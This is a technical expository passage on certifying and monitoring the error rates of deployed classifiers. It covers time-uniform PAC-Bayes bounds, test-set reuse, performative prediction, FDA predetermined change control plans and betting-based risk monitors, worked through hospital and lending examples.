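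*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* gives bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once with a single $\delta$, so they remain valid if the hospital looks at the results to decide when to stop. The main change in the proof is to replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which applies to a non-negative supermartingale, a process that is never negative and whose expected next value is never above its current one. If the process starts with a mean of at most 1, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The product $M_m$ meets these conditions, so the limit on the accumulated loss holds at every step and is no looser than it would be for a single step.

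The paper's version for bounded losses has a sharper constant and lets the loss function change over time, as long as the past determines it. The loss at each step can therefore be that of whichever vote the hospital is using. For error rates, the margin after $t$ patients is

$$\frac\lambda8+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

If the hospital sets $\lambda$ for 10,000 patients, the margin is 6.7 percentage points after 1,000 patients, 1.8 after 5,000 and 1.2 after 10,000. The limit for the ten monthly votes falls from 7.4% to 6.2%.

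The Seeger–Maurer bound is harder to extend because the binary KL divergence doesn't split into a sum over patients. The paper divides time into periods that double in length and gives each a share of $\delta$. Let $\bar t$ be the largest power of two that is no larger than $t$. The right-hand side of the bound becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{\bar t}}{\delta}+\ln\!\big(1.645\,(\log_2 2t)^2\big)}{\bar t}.$$

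At 10,000 patients, $\bar t$ is 8,192 and the last term in the numerator is 5.8, so the hospital's limit rises from 11.5% to 12.1%. The hospital can avoid this increase by committing not to look before it has 10,000 patients. The original right-hand side is then valid at every later time, but it no longer shrinks as more patients arrive.

Unlike the online theorem, this bound uses one prior throughout and limits the risk of the current posterior. A hospital that changes only the weights on its 100 voters can do so as often as it likes and always have a valid limit on the risk of the latest randomised classifier.

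In return, the patients must be i.i.d. If a second clinic joins after 6,000 patients, the time-uniform Seeger–Maurer bound can fail just as the ordinary one can. The bounds on accumulated loss have no explicit condition on the data, but the paper warns that there is "no free lunch". They limit the losses expected given the past, and those losses may have little to do with the next patient. Enabe and Provasi's anytime bound allows the mix of inputs to change but assumes that each input keeps the same label probabilities.

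### Reusing the same test patients

The hospital's other certificate comes from the 2,000 test patients, on whom its fixed vote made 100 errors. The kl form of the test bound gives an upper limit of 6.3% on the vote's error rate. As Frey and colleagues noted, a developer who changes the algorithm after seeing test results strictly needs a new test set. If the hospital can't collect one, it can reuse the old one with a smaller $\delta$. How much smaller depends on how much the developers learned from each test.

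The calculation counts the versions that the developers could have ended up testing. If they fix 20 versions before anyone runs a test, the hospital uses $\delta/20$ for each. Suppose instead that they learn only "pass" or "fail" after each test and build the next version in response. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, which makes $2^{20}-1$ in 20 rounds. The developers test only 20 of these, but which 20 depends on the test patients, so $\delta$ has to cover them all.

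The table gives the limit for a version that makes 100 errors on the 2,000 patients.

| Use of the test set | Possible versions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | 6.3% |
| 20 versions fixed in advance | 20 | 6.9% |
| Up to 20 rounds, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 6.9% |
| 20 rounds, one bit of feedback after each | about a million | 8.3% |
| 20 rounds, exact error count after each | about $10^{63}$ | 17.8% |

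Stopping at the first pass loosens the limit only slightly because the developers continue only after a failure. For example, they can reach the fifth version only by failing four times. An exact error count can take 2,001 values, so it gives them far more information than the one bit in a pass or fail. If they see which patients the vote got wrong, the number of possible versions is so large that the limit becomes useless.

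The developers don't have to write down how they respond to feedback, but that feedback must be all they learn about the test patients. An auditor should therefore ask for a log of every test and of exactly what the developers saw. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the development team to hold the data and report only whether a version passed.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) develops this argument and shows how badly ordinary reuse of held-out data can mislead. In one experiment the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst chose variables by checking whether each one correlated with the label in the same direction in the training data and the held-out data. With 500 variables chosen this way, the classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate on the held-out data, because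 the analyst had repeated this simple check on thousands of variables.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, reveals less about the held-out data. When an analyst asks for an average, the algorithm compares its values in the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The guarantee relies on differential privacy, which also allowed Dziugaite and Roy to use a prior that depends on the certified data.

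PAC-Bayesian bounds allow one kind of data reuse without an extra correction. After seeing the results on its 10,000 certification patients, the hospital may still change the weights of its 100 voters, but it may not add a new voter built to correct their errors on those patients.

Testing each version on new patients brings its limit back to 6.3%, but a hospital that issues 20 such certificates at $\delta=0.05$ should expect up to one to be false. For all 20 to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs $\delta/20$, which raises the limit to 6.9% again. When all the versions are fixed in advance, collecting 40,000 test patients therefore gives no lower limit than reusing the same 2,000. New patients are worth collecting when the developers have already learned a lot about the old ones, or when the population may have changed.

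### Models that change the cases they meet

New test data don't solve the problem when the software itself changes the population. Perdomo and co-authors (2020) called this performative prediction. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from using the model $\theta$, the performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

The model appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also influences the cases on which it makes them.

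Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and each applicant's score is their percentage chance of repaying. The lender predicts repayment for scores of 50 or more. This rule is wrong for 25% of past applicants, and no other rule does better. With 10,000 past applicants, the kl test bound certifies an error rate of at most 26.1%.

The lender now uses the rule to grant loans, and applicants learn where the threshold is. Anyone up to 20 points short finds a way to reach it, for example by moving debt to a relative, without becoming more likely to repay. The rule now predicts that applicants who would have scored between 30 and 50 will repay, but only about 40% of them do, so the error rate rises to 29%. The 26.1% figure still holds for past applicants, but not for the ones the lender now gets.

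Retraining helps slowly. The lender sees that people with exactly 50 points are poor risks and raises the threshold to 51, but applicants then aim for 51. This continues until the threshold reaches 60, where about half of the people who score exactly 60 repay and the lender has no reason to move again. Perdomo and co-authors call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Its error rate here is about 26%. A lender that anticipated the applicants' response would go straight to 70, where only people who would have scored at least 50 can reach the threshold, and would have an error rate of 25%.

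During retraining, each certificate applies only to applicants who were responding to the previous threshold. Data the lender collects at a threshold of 50, for example, can certify a threshold of 51 only for applicants who were aiming for 50. Adding the total variation distance between the two populations would give a valid limit, but this distance is 21 percentage points because the whole cluster of applicants moves from one score to the next. Once the threshold is stable at 60, the data come from the same rule the lender will keep using, so an ordinary test is valid again for as long as applicants respond in the same way.

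Perdomo and co-authors prove when repeated retraining reaches such a point. They measure the change in population with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other. In the example this is only 0.4 points when the threshold rises by one. Suppose that a change in the model of size $s$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon s$. Suppose also that the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, so that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Then each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

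$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma},$$

and the process converges if this ratio is below 1. The 0-1 loss is neither smooth nor convex, so the theorem helps a developer to design the training but doesn't bound an error rate.

None of the PAC-Bayesian bounds above limits the performative risk of a model before its owner installs it. The online theorem comes closest because it allows each example to depend on everything before it, so the bound still holds when applicants react to the models they have faced. If the lender eventually learns every applicant's outcome, it can certify the average error rate over the period in which it changed its thresholds. That certificate doesn't cover how people will respond to the next threshold. To certify a new threshold, the lender has to install it, wait for applicants to adapt, and test it on the people who then apply. A short trial may underestimate the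 risk if applicants haven't yet learned the threshold.

### Outcomes the system prevents anyone from seeing

The lender also won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even if applicants never changed their behaviour, the lender's records would show only its mistaken approvals, not its mistaken refusals. The hospital has the same problem if surgeons stop taking tissue from patients whom the software classifies as benign.

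The remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose 4,000 applicants fail the lender's rule, but the lender grants loans to a random 5% of them anyway. If 60 of these 200 people repay, each represents 20 applicants, so the lender estimates that 1,200 of the 4,000 would have repaid. The kl form gives an upper limit of 38.3% on the probability that an applicant who fails the rule would repay. The random loans cost money, but without them the lender has no evidence about this group. The hospital could likewise give the full examination to a random sample of patients with a benign result.

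*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends this idea to a system that changes its decision rule after each batch of data. It weights the observed outcomes to estimate how a new rule would have performed, with a correction that limits the influence of very large weights. With a prior fixed before any data arrive, the bound holds for all batches and all posteriors at once. After $k+1$ batches of $m$ decisions, the margin for the KL divergence and the confidence level is

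$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda(k+1)m}.$$

Data collected under all the earlier rules therefore count towards the certificate for the next one. Setting $k=0$ gives the bound for a single batch, and setting $m=1$ lets the rule change after every decision. Unlike the online theorem, this result bounds the risk of a new rule. It covers decisions that determine which outcomes the lender sees, but not applicants who change their scores in response to the rule.

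### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the new version. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. In December 2024, the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI, and it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

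The guidance recommends three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and identifies whether they will be automatic and whether they will be the same at every site. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

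This suits certificates, which also depend on what the issuer fixed in advance. The maker of the hospital's software could commit in its plan to changing only the weights of the 100 listed voters, using at least 5,000 new patients each time, and releasing an update only if the limit is below 12%. The plan could also set the number of attempts allowed on each test set and the feedback that developers may receive, so that the correct $\delta$ is known before the first test. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should explain how it will keep test data apart from training data, but it doesn't have to use a particular bound.

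A plan can't specify how doctors and patients will react to the device. If surgeons come to trust the software and examine fewer of the patients it calls benign, later test sets will lack the missed cancers that the acceptance criteria are meant to detect. The manufacturer would have to include the random examinations in its protocol from the start.

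## Monitoring a certificate in use

The held-out test puts an upper bound of 5.9% on the risk of the hospital's fixed vote, which the hospital rounds up to 6%. Once the vote is in use, the hospital keeps learning diagnoses from surgery, and it wants to know if the risk rises above 6%.

An ordinary significance test isn't valid if the hospital repeats it every month, for the same reason that a certificate isn't valid if it is recomputed while data arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard limit meant to be wrong 10% of the time. When they rechecked it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing $\delta$ among the checks restores the guarantee but makes real changes harder to detect.

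### A test by betting

The hospital can instead place imaginary bets that the risk is above 6%. It starts with a wealth of 1. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the vote is wrong about the $i$-th labelled patient and 0 otherwise. After $t$ labels the wealth is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-0.06)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ can be any number from 0 to $1/0.06$, a range that keeps the wealth from becoming negative. The hospital may base the stake on earlier patients but has to fix it before seeing the next one. The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta=0.05$.

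The guarantee requires the vote's conditional risk to stay at or below the certified level:

$$\Pr[X_i=1\mid\text{everything before patient }i]\le 0.06.$$

Each bet then multiplies the wealth by a factor with a mean of at most 1. If the hospital stops betting as soon as it raises an alarm, its mean wealth after $t$ labels is still at most 1. Let $p_t$ be the probability of an alarm by then. The wealth is at least $1/\delta$ whenever an alarm has been raised, so the mean is also at least $p_t/\delta$. Therefore $p_t\le\delta$ for every $t$, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. This is Ville's inequality, which the time-uniform bounds also use.

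The condition allows the mix of patients to change, as long as the risk stays low. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) also treats safe changes in the inputs as part of normal operation. But the condition applies at every step, so a low average risk isn't enough. If each patient supplies ten identical images and the classifier misreads the first, it will misread the next nine too. With the stake used below, six errors in a row take the wealth from 1 to 21, so a single patient can cause an alarm. The hospital should therefore count each patient as one example, as in the certificate.

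The 6% limit also had a 5% chance of being false from the start, so if the risk has not changed since the test, the probability of an alarm is at most 10%.

### How long an alarm takes

If the hospital expects the risk to rise to $q$, the stake that makes its wealth grow fastest is $(q-0.06)/(0.06\times0.94)$. For $q=10\%$, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.67 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.957. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.06)\approx 0.0119$ per label, so the alarm takes about

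$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0119}\approx 250\text{ labels}.$$

The actual average delay is slightly higher because the last bet usually takes the wealth past 20. The delay varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 220 labels.

If the risk rises only to 7%, detecting the rise takes about 3,550 labels even with the best stake for that rate. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the increase in risk. The table shows what happens when the hospital guesses the new rate wrongly, or splits its initial wealth equally between two guesses.

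| New risk | Bet tuned to 10% | Bet tuned to 7% | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80 labels | 210 labels | 90 labels |
| 10% | 250 labels | 520 labels | 300 labels |
| 8% | 3,500 labels | 1,200 labels | 1,400 labels |
| 7% | usually no alarm | 3,550 labels | 4,400 labels |

These delays assume that the risk rises on the day monitoring starts. If the vote's error rate instead stays at its earlier 5% for the first 1,000 labels, the bet tuned to 10% reduces the wealth to less than a millionth of its starting value. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the hospital needs about 1,570 more labels for the wealth to reach 20.

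It can avoid most of this delay by keeping some wealth in reserve. Suppose it starts a new test every 1,000 labels and gives the $j$-th test an initial wealth of $1/(j(j+1))$. These amounts add to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth. The second test starts with a wealth of 1/6 and takes about 400 labels to detect the rise.

A monitor can instead give every new test a full wealth of 1. This detects late changes faster but guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms, so a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses weights on the starting times to provide either guarantee.

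### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method for users who care only about harmful changes. They compute an upper limit on the risk before deployment, then update a lower limit on the risk in use as labels arrive. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. One way to compute the lower limit is to bet against each possible risk level and take the highest level against which the bettor's wealth has reached $1/\delta$.

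In one experiment, a small network trained on clean MNIST digits was given distorted ones in batches of 50. The alarm was set for a 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate, and each setting was run 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically was consistently harmful, though this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the alarm was set for a five-percentage-point drop in how often the set contained the correct label. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused such a drop.

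When the risk drifts, the method tracks the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. This allows brief increases that would violate the betting test's condition, but it reacts slowly to late changes. If the risk is 5% for 10,000 patients and then jumps to 10%, the running risk doesn't reach 6% until another 2,500 patients have arrived, and detecting the change may take longer still.

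### Monitors that react to any change

Conformal test martingales instead track the winnings from bets on p-values. Each new case gets a score for how badly the model's prediction fits its label, and its p-value is the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If the data keep the same distribution, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Winning by betting on many small p-values is therefore evidence that the distribution has changed.

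But the change may be harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model that starts to see more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict. Their method estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the earlier scores to match, so it raises an alarm only if the reweighted scores still don't fit. In a test on medical survey data, the model's prediction ranges became more reliable after the shift, and only the standard monitor, not the reweighted one, raised an alarm.

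They also used neural networks on three data sets, with 200 random runs for each, to compare how long the tests took to detect harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The first two columns of results are for tests with a false-alarm probability of 1%. The last two are for versions that restart and average at least 20,000 observations between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev–Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev–Ramdas, restarting |
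|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH is three to five times as fast as the Podkopaev–Ramdas test, but with restarts their speeds are much closer. The Podkopaev–Ramdas test raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the error measure has risen, whereas WATCH can raise one because the scores changed or because it estimated the new mix of inputs badly. A WATCH alarm is therefore a good reason to check whether the risk exceeds the hospital's 6% limit, but it does not show that it does.

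The false-alarm guarantee for WATCH also needed a correction. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. Without this condition, the p-values can be dependent even when each is uniformly distributed. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and they report that their experiments are unaffected.

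A second monitor in WATCH tracks only the inputs, to help find the cause of an alarm. If it detects no change, Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If both monitors detect a change, they attribute the alarm to an extreme change in the inputs, although both kinds of change could have occurred. An input monitor alone would miss a pure concept shift, such as a stricter definition of malignancy.

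Other monitors are designed not to track the error rate. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a lender's risk scores still separate good loans from bad ones as strongly as they should. The test doesn't use the total number of defaults each month, so it can't replace a test of the overall error rate.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose the hospital classifies 1,000 patients a month and surgery confirms each diagnosis two months later. If the risk rises to 10%, the 250 patients whose labels are needed for an alarm arrive in about a week, but the alarm comes more than nine weeks after the change because of the delay in confirming diagnoses. By then the vote has classified about 2,250 patients and made about 90 more errors than it would have at 6%. Huang and colleagues point out that late outcomes may also reflect conditions that no longer hold, so a model that adapts strongly to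 them can get worse.

Uneven delays in labelling can bias the test. In the hospital's test set, the vote was wrong for 6.2% of the patients whose results it called malignant and 4.4% of those whose results it called benign. If surgeons check malignant results first, the vote's error rate on the early labels is above 6%, even though its overall rate is 5%. The hospital should process labels in the order patients arrived, or wait until a whole batch is complete.

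*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring substitute signals while outcomes are pending. Its evaluation uses simple thresholds instead of a betting test, so the results have no guarantee against false alarms.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a deployed model's error rate by combining a few true labels with many guesses from a second model. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 9% on a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample they imply 8%, but the true rate there is 10%. The guesses are two points too low on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate for the large one is 11%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, provided both samples come from the same population.

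They tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, allowing a false-alarm probability of 25%. In an image task, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The unlabelled inputs therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160 in the image task, and from about 250 to 220 in the question-answering task.

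In the image experiment, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a monitor that also works without true labels, for models that keep updating in use. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's confidence.

### Labels for only some cases

Suppose surgeons operate only on patients whose cases the vote classifies as malignant, and only those patients get a confirmed diagnosis. If the vote starts to miss 120 cancers per 2,000 patients instead of 60, its true risk rises from 5% to 8%, but the error rate among patients with a confirmed diagnosis rises only from 6.2% to 6.8%. Collecting more of these diagnoses won't reveal the additional missed cancers.

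A separate test on a random 5% of patients with benign results would reveal it, but slowly. If the certified error rate for this group were also 6% and the actual rate rose to 10%, the test would again need about 250 labels. Collecting them would take 5,000 patients with benign results, or more than seven months at this hospital. Doubling the sampling rate would halve the delay.

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of random checks to a system that changes its own settings as evidence accumulates. The paper weights each observed loss by one over its chance of being observed.

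### Betting that a system is safe

One system answers each question with either a slow "thinking" language model or a fast one. It uses the fast model when that model's uncertainty score is below a threshold, but also runs the slow model on a small random sample of those questions. Comparing the two answers lets it estimate how much a given threshold would reduce accuracy.

For every threshold, the system bets that the loss is below the permitted level $\epsilon$. It adopts a threshold only when the wealth from the bets on that threshold and on each lower one is at least $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of ever using an unsafe threshold. This is the reverse of the hospital's alarm, because the system starts with the slow model for every question and uses it less often only once it has enough evidence that doing so is safe.

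That evidence takes time to collect. If the system checks 5% of the fast answers, one disagreement counts almost twenty times, so the bets must be small to keep the wealth positive. With $\epsilon=8\%$ and $\alpha=0.1$, even a threshold that never causes a disagreement needs about 550 questions. Yu and colleagues shorten this stage by checking more answers at the start.

In one experiment at these settings, the system called the slow model for 19% of questions, used 59% as many tokens as the slow model alone would have, and kept the observed loss below 8%. The loss measures disagreement with the slow model, so it does not count errors that both models make.

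The guarantee is also weaker when the questions change over time. It then covers only a weighted average of past risk, and only under a more cautious rule for choosing thresholds. Yu and colleagues still recommend the original rule because it kept the loss low in their experiments. A threshold that gained much wealth on easy questions can stay in use for some time after the questions become harder.

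### What to do after an alarm

An alarm in the hospital's test means that the conditional risk exceeded 6% at some point, or that an event with a probability of at most 5% occurred. The alarm doesn't show the current risk or the cause. The hospital should return to a procedure that doesn't depend on the 6% limit, such as having a pathologist examine every sample. An older version of the software is a safe fallback only if its certificate covers the patients the hospital sees now.

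After an alarm, the hospital needs a new test. The error rate at the time of the alarm usually overestimates the true rate, because an unlucky run can trigger the alarm as well as a real change. A fresh random sample of 2,000 patients gives a valid new limit on the same vote's error rate. The hospital should decide on these steps before monitoring starts, when nobody has a reason to dismiss an alarm.

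The hospital learns much less if no alarm comes. Suppose the risk has been 7% since the first day, so the certificate no longer holds. Even if the hospital uses the best stake for that rate, the chance of an alarm within 1,000 labels is less than 10%.

To show that the risk is still below 6%, the hospital has to bet in the other direction, as Yu and colleagues do, against the hypothesis that the risk is at least 6%. If the true risk is 5%, this takes about 3,200 labels, and the result applies only to the period when the hospital collected them.
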